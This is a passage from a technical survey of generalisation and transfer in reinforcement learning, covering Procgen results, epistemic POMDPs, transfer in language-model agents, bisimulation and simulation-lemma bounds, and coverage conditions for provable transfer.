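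Of the 55 environments in the survey, 21 generate at least some of their content from such seeds. Starting states vary in 42, rewards in 20 and dynamics in 19. Only one varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone. The usual evidence on generalisation in reinforcement learning is therefore mostly about new layouts and appearances, and less about new goals or physics.

### How many levels are enough?

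Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the gap in CoinRun, a game they designed for the purpose. The agent starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. They trained each agent for 256 million steps, either on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. They then tested each agent on new levels from the same generator, without further training, and repeated the experiment five times.

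The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a small network with three convolutional layers and by a deeper one called IMPALA.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
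| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The small network overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels, and slightly even with 16,000. The number of levels needed depends on both the network and the game. With 4,000 levels, the gap between training and new levels was about 12 points for the small network and 2 for IMPALA. In a maze game where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, an IMPALA network with added memory solved 99% of its 16,000 training mazes but 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes.

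In these results an environment behaves much like a labelled example, since training on more of them narrows the gap between training and test scores. But in a harder variant of CoinRun with several coins per level, the training score rose from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 15.2 with 409,600, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels acts as a curriculum, because its easy levels teach skills the agent needs for the hard ones.

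*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the approach to a set of 16 games called Procgen. The standard test trains an agent on 200 levels of a game and evaluates it on the full range of levels. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues ran this test on all 16 games, scoring random play as 0 and optimal play as 1. Most of their agents scored about 0.9 on the training levels. The best score on new levels was 0.674, from an agent that used sharper images than the usual 64 by 64 pixels and a network better suited to them. The best score with the standard IMPALA network was 0.527. Part of the gap therefore came from image resolution and network design, but the best agent still scored about 0.23 lower on new levels than on training levels.

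### A guessing game

A gap like this could arise because the network has seen too few examples, as in supervised learning, but Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that there is also a further problem. They demonstrate it by turning image classification into a decision problem. In each episode, the agent sees one picture of a piece of clothing from a standard dataset with ten labels. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent must guess again about the same picture, up to 20 times.

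The picture determines the label, so the problem is fully observed, and the best policy is to name the right label at once. An agent can learn to do this for every training picture, but the label of a new picture will sometimes be uncertain. Suppose that, given all the agent has learned, the label is "shirt" with probability 0.6, "coat" with 0.3 and "dress" with 0.1.

| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
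|---|---|
| Say "shirt" every time | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| Say "shirt", then guess at random among the three | 0.4 × (1 + 2) = 1.2 |
| Try the labels in order of probability | 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 |

All three strategies are 60% accurate on the first guess, which is all that supervised classification measures. They differ only in what happens after a mistake. The best strategy tries the labels from most to least likely, which requires memory because the picture looks the same after a wrong guess.

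An agent without memory does best by choosing at random. If it picks label y with probability π(y), it makes 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses on average when y is correct. Minimising the expected total gives

π(y) proportional to √p(y)

In the example, the agent should guess "shirt" about 47% of the time, "coat" 33% and "dress" 19%. It then makes about 1.7 wrong guesses per picture instead of 8, but it is a worse classifier because its first guess is right only 40% of the time. The rule assumes a discount factor of 1. With a discount factor of 0, only the first guess counts, so the best policy is again to name the most likely label.

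Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. They filled its replay buffer with every possible guess for every training picture, so poor exploration could not explain a failure. On new pictures, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until the episode ended. Two other agents, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked by elimination, performed equally well in training and did better on the test. DQN had solved its training problem correctly, but an MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory, so training did not reward the agent for having a second guess ready.

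### Uncertainty as a hidden state

In the three-state example, the agent could not see which version it was in. In the guessing game the context is in plain view, but the agent does not know what follows from it. Ghosh and colleagues show that the two situations have the same mathematical form. They treat the agent's ignorance as a hidden part of the state, which makes the problem a partially observable MDP, or POMDP:

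1. Begin with a prior distribution over the decision problems that might be the true one.
2. Update it with what the training contexts show. The result is a posterior distribution over the problems that are still possible.
3. At the start of each episode, draw one problem from the posterior without telling the agent which.
4. Let the agent act in that problem until the episode ends.

They call this the epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means relating to knowledge. If the prior is right, a policy's average return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time, so the best policy for the epistemic POMDP is also the best policy for new contexts. That policy in general needs memory or randomness, even if the true problem needs neither. The uncertainty in the epistemic POMDP shrinks as the agent sees more contexts, whereas a contextual MDP with a hidden context remains partially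 observed however long the agent trains. This fits the CoinRun results, where the generalization gap nearly vanished with enough training levels.

A policy that is optimal in most of the possible problems can still have a poor average reward. Suppose that an action gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of the possible problems and −200 in the other 1%, while doing nothing gives 0. Always taking the action is optimal in 99% of the problems, but its average reward is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 per step. Choosing between acting and doing nothing with equal probability loses only half as much on average.

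The best policy for a distribution over problems can consist of actions that are not best in any of them. For example, if there are two equally likely problems and two risky actions, each with a reward of 1 in one problem and −2 in the other, both actions average −0.5. An agent without memory should then do nothing, for a reward of 0, although one of the risky actions would be better in either problem. Combining the best policies for the separate problems would never produce this choice.

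Supervised learning mostly avoids this difficulty because a classifier's prediction doesn't affect the next input. When uncertain, the classifier predicts the most likely label, and every mistake counts equally. In reinforcement learning, a mistake affects the rest of the episode, but the agent can also learn from it.

### Tests on Procgen

Ghosh and colleagues then built an approximate method called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on its own random resample of the training levels, and penalises each for differing too much from the combined policy. The combined policy gives every action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. When the four prefer different actions, the agent spreads its probability across those actions.

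The comparison between LEEP and PPO used four Procgen games, chosen because earlier work had found large generalisation gaps there. Each agent trained on 200 levels, with five random seeds per game. LEEP had higher test returns on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched PPO on BigFish with less variation between seeds. Its generalisation gap was smaller on all four. With only 50 Maze training levels, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of the untrained, random policy, but LEEP's did not. Four policies trained without LEEP's penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so the benefit did not come only from having several networks.

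LEEP has no memory, so it can hedge but cannot rule out options the way the best guesser does. Its four policies also only roughly approximate a full posterior, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment supports the claim that hedging helps, but does not show how much of the gap comes from uncertainty.

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) tested trained PPO agents on new levels, both by drawing actions at random from the policy's probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. In the game Miner, the same networks scored 5.93 with random draws and 0.60 with the most probable action, while an agent that pressed buttons at random scored 1.17. Keshari suggests that always taking the most probable action may repeat a failing sequence where random draws would eventually get through, much as DQN repeated its wrong label, but did not isolate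 the cause. In FruitBot, the most probable action did better, scoring 25.79 against 22.89.

Keshari also found that the gap between training and test scores is hard to interpret without a random player's score. In Heist, agents trained for 25 million steps scored 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on new ones, where random play earned 3.15. The agents had learned a good deal, but it did not measurably help on new levels. The PPO agents that LEEP outperformed in Heist may therefore have been playing close to chance. However, Keshari's agents had a small training budget, and most were weaker than those in standard Procgen experiments.

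### Language models

Training a language model with reinforcement learning fits the contextual MDP well. The prompt is the context, and the programmer's collection of prompts determines its distribution. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and a typical reward is 1 for a correct final answer. If we treat the whole answer as one action, the problem is a contextual bandit, and the distribution of prompts corresponds to P(X).

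When a language model generates text one token at a time, only the prompt has a fixed distribution. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so a change in the policy changes the inputs. If the model can use tools, its inputs also include search results, error messages and web pages, which depend on its tool calls. Training on a fixed set of prompts therefore resembles training on a fixed set of game levels.

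Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured transfer between five text environments. The agent buys products on a simulated website in WebShop, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, crafts Minecraft items in TextCraft, does household chores in ALFWorld, and acts in a grid world in BabyAI. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, in one environment at a time and tested it in all five. The scores below are averages over eight attempts per task.

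| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training in one environment raised the score there by 41.5 points on average and in the other environments by 3.44. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters gained 50.7 points in the training environment and 3.32 in the others. Transfer helped the larger model in 15 of 20 cases, with changes ranging from a gain of 18.5 points to a loss of 18.3. The effect also depended on direction. Training on SearchQA added 18.5 points on WebShop, because the agent learned to write better searches and pick out the relevant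 details, but training on WebShop added only 2.1 on SearchQA.

The worst loss came from the interface. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on the list. In WebShop, which has no such list, its score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Text environments meet the contextual MDP's requirement of a fixed action set only formally, because they share the same token-level actions but differ in which commands are valid.

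Transfer was much stronger within a single environment. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model on only the easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Moving to a new task in a familiar environment is a smaller change than moving to a new environment.

One of their case studies resembles the guessing game, but with words. The model trained on ALFWorld had to answer a question using a search engine, and its first search failed. It kept issuing nearly the same search, got the same results and never recovered. The model trained on SearchQA also failed at first, but refined its searches until one worked. Both models could read their earlier attempts, but the ALFWorld model had not learned to use a failed search as information.

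*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) also found uneven transfer, in language models that work inside harnesses, the software that manages a model's inputs and tools. Training on the short version of a single task helped on some unseen tasks but not on others. If the model had only learned to use the harness better, the gains would probably have been more even.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports broader transfer, but for a different kind of learning, in which a model learns to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's action. In one experiment, the model trained with reinforcement learning on data from computer terminals only. Its score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 on terminals within 100 training steps. It also rose from 52.0 to 63.5 on software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 on web search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 on tool calls through MCP, a standard for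 connecting models to other programs.

A model that predicts an environment's response learns the one-step outcome, which does not depend on the agent's policy. That could be why prediction carried over better than acting, but the two studies used different models, environments and scores, so they cannot confirm this. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes its gains, which appeared within the first 10 training steps, to training that reinforced general knowledge of how environments behave. Gains this early could also come from something simpler that the four kinds of data share, such as learning to answer as an environment would instead of as an assistant.

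## How can the difference between two decision problems be measured?

Training a language model in one text environment greatly improved its performance in some others and badly hurt it in one. Researchers would like to predict such results by measuring how different two problems are before moving an agent between them. Supervised learning has a well-known measure of this difference, but one of its terms depends on a fixed input distribution.

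### The supervised measure

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error that a classifier makes on the target:

error on target ≤ error on source + ½ × divergence + λ

The full bound also has a term for limited data, which shrinks as the samples grow. For any two classifiers the learner could choose, the rate at which they disagree may differ between source and target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest such difference. λ (lambda) is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single available classifier achieves. If λ is large, no available classifier does well on both problems.

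In the earlier example of clothes photographs, 20% of source pictures and 80% of target pictures showed clothes outdoors, and the classifier's error was 0.10 on the source and 0.25 on the target. If two available classifiers disagree on exactly the outdoor pictures, half the divergence is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With a λ of 0.04, the bound is 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.74. This is far above the true error of 0.25, but only λ, which the method assumes is small, requires target labels. A programmer can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, because the two sets differ more when they are easier to tell apart.

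For a decision problem, we can replace the classifier with a policy and its error with the return it loses compared with the best policy. The source error becomes the return the policy loses in the source problem, and λ becomes the smallest combined loss of any single policy across the two problems. For versions 1 and 2 of the three-state problem, λ is 0.5, because going right and picking y is best in version 1 and loses 0.5 in version 2. λ does not depend on how the agent behaves while it learns, but finding it requires solving both problems.

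In reinforcement learning, the divergence depends on the policy. Ben-David and colleagues assume independent samples from two distributions that are fixed before any classifier is chosen, whereas each policy has its own occupancy measure in each problem. Versions 1 and 2 have the same dynamics, so any given policy visits the same states equally often in both. The divergence computed for that policy is therefore zero, even though the best policies for the two versions visit different states. If the learner predicts the Q-values of its own policy, λ also depends on the policy, because those Q-values are the labels.

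Researchers can compare two decision problems by their dynamics and rewards, which do not depend on the policy. But small differences at each step can add up over an episode.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds how much the differences between two decision problems can add up. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on exploration. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a proof and a tighter bound.

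Suppose that two problems have the same states, actions, discount factor and rewards, and that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that for every state and action the dynamics differ by at most e in L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each next state. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s under a fixed policy in one problem, and V̂(s) the same in the other. P(s'|s) is the probability of the next state under that policy. The Bellman equation gives

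V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s'|s) − P̂(s'|s)] V(s') + γ Σ P̂(s'|s) [V(s') − V̂(s')]

The proof bounds the two sums separately:

1. Every V(s') lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), the return from a reward of 1 at every step.
2. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting the midpoint 1/(2(1 − γ)) from every V(s') does not change the sum that contains P − P̂. After the subtraction, no value is further than 1/(2(1 − γ)) from zero. That part of the equation is therefore at most γe/(2(1 − γ)).
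3. Let D be the largest difference in value in any state. The sum that contains V − V̂ is an average of such differences, so that part is at most γD.
4. Together, D ≤ γe/(2(1 − γ)) + γD. Solving for D gives

D ≤ γe / (2(1 − γ)²)

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much one wrong step can change the value, and the other reflects how many steps can go wrong. If the rewards also differ by up to r, the bound grows by r/(1 − γ).

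In a simple example with γ = 0.99, the loss in value is 33.1 and the lemma's bound is 49.5. In the first problem, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, so the state's value is 100. In the second, the agent has a 0.005 chance per step of falling into a state with no reward and no way out. The probability of staying falls by 0.005 and the probability of leaving rises by 0.005, so e = 0.01. The value is now 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or about 66.9.

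The lemma overestimates the loss because it lets another 0.5% of the probability go astray at every step, including probability that has already gone astray. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − e/2)ᵗ, which leads to

D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e/2))

The case above reaches this bound, so no tighter bound is possible under the same assumptions. The table compares the two bounds for e = 0.01.

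| γ | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

With γ = 0.999, the original lemma allows a loss five times as large as the highest possible value.

These bounds compare one policy in two problems. In transfer, we want to know how much an agent loses by using the source's best policy in the target instead of the target's own best policy. The value of each policy changes by at most D between the problems, and no policy beats the source's best policy in the source, so the transferred policy loses at most 2D. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the sharper bound still allows a loss of 66 out of 100.

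The lemma uses e, the largest difference over all states and actions. If one action in one remote state leads somewhere completely different in the second problem, e reaches its maximum of 2 and the bound is almost uninformative, even if no sensible policy ever visits that state. The lemma also requires both problems to have the same states.

### Bisimulation metrics

Bisimulation compares states by what can happen from them, so the states of the two problems do not need to be matched in advance. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup point out in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2004) that this is too strict. If two states lead to a small reward with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51, they are not bisimilar,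 although their values are almost equal.

Ferns and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a distance. In a common form,

d(s, s') = maxₐ { |R(s, a) − R(s', a)| + γ W(P(·|s, a), P(·|s', a)) }

W is the Kantorovich distance, also known as the Wasserstein distance. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where the work of moving probability between two states is the amount moved times the distance d between them. The definition of d is circular because W depends on d, but an algorithm can still compute d by setting all distances to 0 and applying the formula repeatedly until they stop changing.

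Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, define a distance between states of two different problems and prove that it is never smaller than the difference between the states' optimal values. They compare each action with the most similar action in the other problem instead of the one with the same name, so the problems can have different actions.

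The three-state problem is small enough to work out by hand. For each pair of versions, the table gives the distance between their starting states A.

| Versions | Difference in best return | Distance, actions matched by name | Distance, actions matched by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

The distance between versions 2 and 3 comes entirely from the payoff for y in C, a state that the best policy never visits in either version. Castro and Precup call this tendency of the metrics "pessimism" in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs* (2010). Matching actions by similarity reduces the pessimism but does not remove it.

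Castro and Precup used the metric to transfer a policy from a small problem to a large one. For each state in the target, their algorithm does the following:

1. It takes the optimal value of each source state and subtracts that state's distance from the target state. The result is a lower bound on what the transferred action is worth.
2. It picks the source state with the highest bound.
3. It chooses the target action that is closest to the best action in that source state.

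The algorithm therefore does not always use the most similar source state. A source state with a value of 4 at a distance of 1 guarantees a value of at least 3, but one with a value of 10 at a distance of 5 guarantees at least 5. To reduce the pessimism, Castro and Precup also tried an optimistic variant, which measures the distance to a target state by its best-matching action instead of its worst.

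Tao and colleagues criticise the theoretical guarantee of this method because it covers only the source's optimal policy and reflects the effect of a single transferred action. Their own bound covers any policy followed for as long as the agent acts. If the policy is optimal in the source and each target action is the closest match to the source action, the loss is at most

(2/(1 − γ)) × the largest distance between matched states

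The proven bound is 2/(1 − γ) times the distance, which is 200 times the distance when γ = 0.99. Tao and colleagues tested it on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, running 100 trials at each of three discount factors, and it held in every trial. A smaller bound of just twice the distance also held every time. They have not proved the smaller bound, but the results suggest that the proven one is far looser than necessary for typical problems.

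The metric also takes a lot of computation. According to Ferns and colleagues, each round takes on the order of |A||S|⁴ log|S| operations, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For 1,000 states and 5 actions, this is more than 10¹³. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* contrasts this with computing the optimal values directly, which takes a linear program with only |S| variables and |A||S| constraints.

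That 2012 paper also gives a worst case on the order of |S|³ log|S| operations for computing a single Kantorovich distance, so measuring how similar two problems are can take more computation than solving them.

### Comparing solutions instead of models

*A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) divides the measures into two families. Model-based measures, such as bisimulation, compare components of the MDPs. Performance-based measures compare what agents have learned, or measure how much an old solution helps in the new problem. The table gives examples of both.

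| Measure | What it compares | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation distance | Dynamics and rewards | Before transfer, if both models are known |
| Reward distance | Mean squared difference in rewards | Before transfer, if both reward functions are known |
| Compliance | How probable the target's recorded steps would be in the source | Once there are samples from both |
| Q-value distance | Mean squared difference in learned Q-values | After at least partial learning in both |
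| On-line reuse gain | Average reward of an old policy over a few target episodes | During transfer |
| Off-line reuse gain | Learning with and without transfer | After transfer |

Off-line reuse gain measures the benefit of transfer, for example by how much better the agent starts or how much sooner it converges. Visús and colleagues consider it the best measure of similarity, but it cannot help choose a source because it can only be measured after transfer. Model-based measures can be computed before choosing a source, but Visús and colleagues know of no guarantee that the most similar source is similar enough to help.

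Comparing learned policies can also mislead. A simple measure is to count the states in which two policies choose the same action. The best policies for versions 1 and 2 agree in C and differ in A, while those for versions 2 and 3 agree in A and differ in C, so the count is the same for both pairs. Yet the best policy for version 2 loses nothing in version 3 and loses 2 in version 1. Weighting each state by how often the agent visits it would distinguish the pairs, but the measure would then depend on which policy the agent follows.

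*Inter-Task Similarity for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning in Heterogeneous Tasks* (Arredondo Serrano, Martínez Carranza and Sucar Succar, 2021) tests a similarity score on problems that differ in their states and actions. In preliminary results, the score correlated only "to some degree" with the benefit of transfer. Visús and colleagues doubt that any one measure suits all cases, because the benefit also depends on what the agent transfers and how.

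### Measuring the distance takes target data

Transfer is meant to reduce the data needed from the target problem, but most of these measures require such data. Balloch and colleagues consider it difficult or even impossible to determine how similar two problems are, because an agent usually has to act to sample the dynamics and rewards.

Tao and colleagues give a formula for the number of samples that guarantees an accurate estimate of their distance. For 20 states, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives about six million samples of every state-action pair for an estimate within 1 of the true distance with 95% probability. The highest possible value in such a problem is 10. The sample count is a worst-case figure, and far fewer may be enough in practice. But anyone with an accurate model of the target's dynamics and rewards could compute a good policy directly, without transfer.

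One option is to compare only part of the target. Tao and colleagues propose an algorithm for cases where the source is a fully known simulator and the target is the real world. It keeps only the target states with enough samples, estimates their dynamics and rewards, and computes distances for them. Kastner (2022), in *State similarity metrics in reinforcement learning*, studies the MICo distance, a relaxed version of the bisimulation metric that can be estimated from samples.

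Another approach is to measure the difference during learning. With on-line reuse gain, an agent with several old policies tries each for a few episodes in the target and then relies more on those that get the highest reward. The trial episodes also provide training data, and ranking the policies takes less precision than estimating a distance. But this is useful only if the agent has several sources to choose from, and the best of them may still be worse than learning from scratch.

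*ExTra* (Santara, Madan and colleagues, 2019) uses a bisimulation distance to guide exploration. The agent learns the target by Q-learning, but when it explores, it favours actions that resemble the source's best actions. In grid worlds it learned faster than with four standard exploration methods, and the advantage shrank gradually as the source became less similar. A poor source therefore wastes some exploration but does not determine the final policy. However, the method assumes the distances are already known.

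Researchers can also compare descriptions of the problems. Visús and colleagues suggest describing versions of the game Pac-Man by features such as the type of maze and the number of ghosts. This comparison needs no target data, but someone has to know which features matter.

### Usefulness has a direction

A mathematical distance is the same in both directions. Tao and colleagues prove this symmetry for their metric, and the conditions of the simulation lemma are also symmetric. But transfer often helps more in one direction than in the other. The table shows how much an agent loses when it uses the best policy for one version of the three-state problem, unchanged, in another.

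| Source | Target | Return in the target | Best possible return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Version 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Version 2 | Version 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Version 1 | Version 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Version 3 | Version 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Moving from version 2 to version 1 is four times as hard as moving the other way. Agents trained on Atari games also transfer better in one direction than in the other.

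A symmetric distance can still give a valid upper limit on the loss in both directions. But that limit has to cover the direction with the larger loss, so the distance cannot show which of the two problems is the better source for the other.

Reuse gain avoids this limitation because it measures transfer in one direction at a time. Compliance can also differ by direction. If version 2 is the target and its agent always goes left, every step it records is equally possible in version 1, so compliance is 1. If version 1 is the target and its agent goes right and picks y, half of its recorded steps contain a reward of 3 that version 2 never gives, so compliance is 0.5. The difference comes from the policies that collected the data, so a different behaviour policy could change the score even if both problems stayed the same.

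Even a directional measure may fail to capture differences that affect further learning. As sources for version 1, versions 2 and 3 each have a loss of 2 and, when actions are matched by similarity, a distance of 2. But an agent trained on version 2 prefers y in C, while an agent trained on version 3 prefers x. With an exploration rate of 0.1, the agent from version 2 goes right by chance and then picks y in about one in 21 episodes. The agent from version 3 has to make both choices by chance, which happens in about one in 400.

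## When does data from one decision problem provably help in another?

An agent can learn from a million stored episodes how to do well in version 1 of the three-state problem only if some of those episodes include going right and then picking y. Theorems that guarantee a benefit from transfer therefore need a condition on which states and actions the source data contain. They also need a condition on how the source's dynamics relate to the target's.

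### Coverage

In supervised learning, the ratio Pₜ(x)/Pₛ(x) shows how well the source inputs cover the target inputs. The corresponding ratio for decision problems involves two policies. The denominator is the occupancy of the behaviour policy in the source, and the numerator is usually the occupancy of the best policy in the target. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, define

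C = the largest value of d_target(s, a) / d_source(s, a) over all steps, states and actions

Each step of the episode has its own occupancy here. C is a concentrability coefficient. It equals 1 if the dynamics match and the data come from the target's best policy, and it is infinite if the data lack a state this policy visits or an action it takes. The table gives C for version 1 as the target, where the best policy goes right and picks y.

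| Source data | Share of episodes that go right | Share that reach C and pick y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss everywhere | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Coin toss, and going right leads to C only half the time | 0.5 | 0.125 | 8 |
| Left and x, with ε = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 | infinite |

In Wu and colleagues' guarantee for the quality of the final policy, N source episodes count as N/C. Ten thousand episodes of coin tossing count as 2,500, while ten thousand from the agent that prefers left and x count as 25.

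Data that cover only the best policy are enough because the learner is pessimistic. It subtracts a margin from each estimated Q-value, with a larger margin where data are scarce, so it avoids actions that look good only because it has hardly seen them. The passive networks in the tandem experiments had no such margin and chose actions whose values they had overestimated. Older guarantees for learners without a margin required data about everything the learner might try.

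In reinforcement learning, coverage replaces the supervised assumption about input distributions. The source and target occupancies can differ greatly as long as the source data include the states and actions needed for the target task, but a larger difference requires more data.

### Contextual bandits under covariate shift

Contextual bandits fall between supervised and reinforcement learning, because the agent chooses actions but cannot influence its inputs. Cai, Cai and Li (2022), in *Transfer Learning for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, give the example of a hospital that chooses treatments and has records from another hospital. This is covariate shift, because the hospitals see different mixes of patients but a treatment works equally well at both for patients with the same profile.

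Two numbers determine how useful the source records are. One is the transfer exponent τ (tau), which measures how thinly the source covers the target's contexts. Within a small distance r of any target context, the share of source contexts must be at least some constant times r^τ times the share of target contexts. Suppose a patient's profile is a number between 0 and 1, target patients are spread evenly, and source patients become more common in proportion to the number. Then τ = 1. The lowest tenth of the range contains 10% of target patients and 1% of source patients, and the lowest hundredth contains 1% and 0.01%.

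The exploration coefficient κ (kappa) is the number of treatments times the source hospital's lowest probability of choosing any treatment for any relevant patient. Tossing a coin between two treatments gives κ = 1, and ε-greedy choice with ε = 0.1 gives κ = 0.1.

If a treatment's effect changes gradually with the profile, n source records are worth about as much as

(κn)^((d + 2)/(d + 2 + τ))

target patients, up to a constant factor, where d is the number of features in the profile. With d = 1 and τ = 1, 10,000 records are worth about 1,000 target patients if κ = 1, and about 180 if κ = 0.1. The average loss per patient falls as a power of the number of target patients plus this effective number of source patients. The power is the same as without transfer, and it is smaller for profiles with more features. Cai and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a faster rate.

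When κ = 0, the records may be useless. If the other hospital always chose the third of three treatments, even unlimited records would show only that treatment's effect, and the target hospital would still have to compare the other two.

The rate matches the known one for classification under covariate shift, even though a classifier's label also reveals which other answers would have been wrong. Seeing what every treatment would have done would not improve how a doctor's loss depends on the two sample sizes. Having to choose actions in a bandit therefore adds a condition on exploration but does not slow the rate. In longer problems, the effect of poor exploration multiplies from step to step, as with the 400 in the coverage table.

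### Shared features

Overlap in raw states is a demanding condition for an agent that sees camera images, because almost no image occurs twice. A common remedy is to learn features in the source problems, freeze them, and learn only a simple function of them in the target. Supervised theory of this method assumed that all tasks have the same input distribution. Agarwal, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this assumption does not suit reinforcement learning, where the state distribution depends on the policy. They make assumptions about the dynamics instead. In each problem k,

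P_k(s'|s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ_k(s')

where φ(s, a) and μ_k(s') are lists of d numbers. The features φ are the same in every problem, while μ_k can differ. The target must also satisfy

μ_target(s') = Σₖ αₖ(s') μ_k(s')

The coefficients αₖ can depend on the next state s', so if an action in the target can lead to s', the same action must be able to lead there in at least one source.

For example, a robot might move through buildings that have the same floor plan but different wall colours and lighting. The features φ describe its position and action, and μ_k describes what each position looks like in building k. The target building may look like one source in some rooms and like another in others, but every view in the target must occur in some source. If the target's dynamics are a fixed mixture of the sources' dynamics, the αₖ sum to 1. The αₖ can be much larger if views that are rare in the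 sources are common in the target.

The method, RepTransfer, also assumes that some policy in each source explores every direction of the feature space, and that the learner's candidate functions include the correct ones. It works as follows:

1. In each source, the agent explores without a reward until it has a policy that covers the features.
2. For every pair of sources, the programmer takes a state and action that the agent reached in one, resets the other's simulator to them and draws a next state. A simulator then starts from that state, tries a random action and records the result.
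3. The learner fits a single set of features to all of these records.
4. In the target, the agent learns Q-values as a linear function of the frozen features, with a bonus for uncertain actions.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the agent's regret in the target grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The bound does not depend on the number of raw states, and it is the same as for an agent that knew the true features from the start, apart from a factor that depends on the αₖ. On the source side, the bound on simulator queries is much larger. It grows with the seventh power of the episode length, which for 25 steps is a factor of about six billion. The theorem shows that transfer can work under these assumptions, but it does not give a realistic estimate of how many queries are needed.

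### Why the simulator matters

Step 2 needs generative access, the ability to sample the outcome of any action in any state. Agarwal and colleagues show that under the same assumptions, transfer can fail if the agent can only run ordinary episodes in the sources.

In the counterexample, every problem has two hidden situations. Action a₁ earns a reward of 1 in situation 1 and nothing in situation 2, and action a₂ does the reverse. The first source shows the situations as two red images, R1 and R2, and the second shows them as two blue images, B1 and B2. The target shows all four images equally often.

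| Image | Best action | Correct features | Wrong features |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | a₁ | 1 | 1 |
| R2 | a₂ | 2 | 2 |
| B1 | a₁ | 1 | 2 |
| B2 | a₂ | 2 | 1 |

In each source, the situations are numbered arbitrarily, so both sets of features fit the data equally well. The wrong set makes R1 and B2 look identical even though they need different actions, so any policy that relies on it earns at most 0.5 on average, while the best possible return is 1. A learner has at least an even chance of choosing the wrong set, however many episodes it plays.

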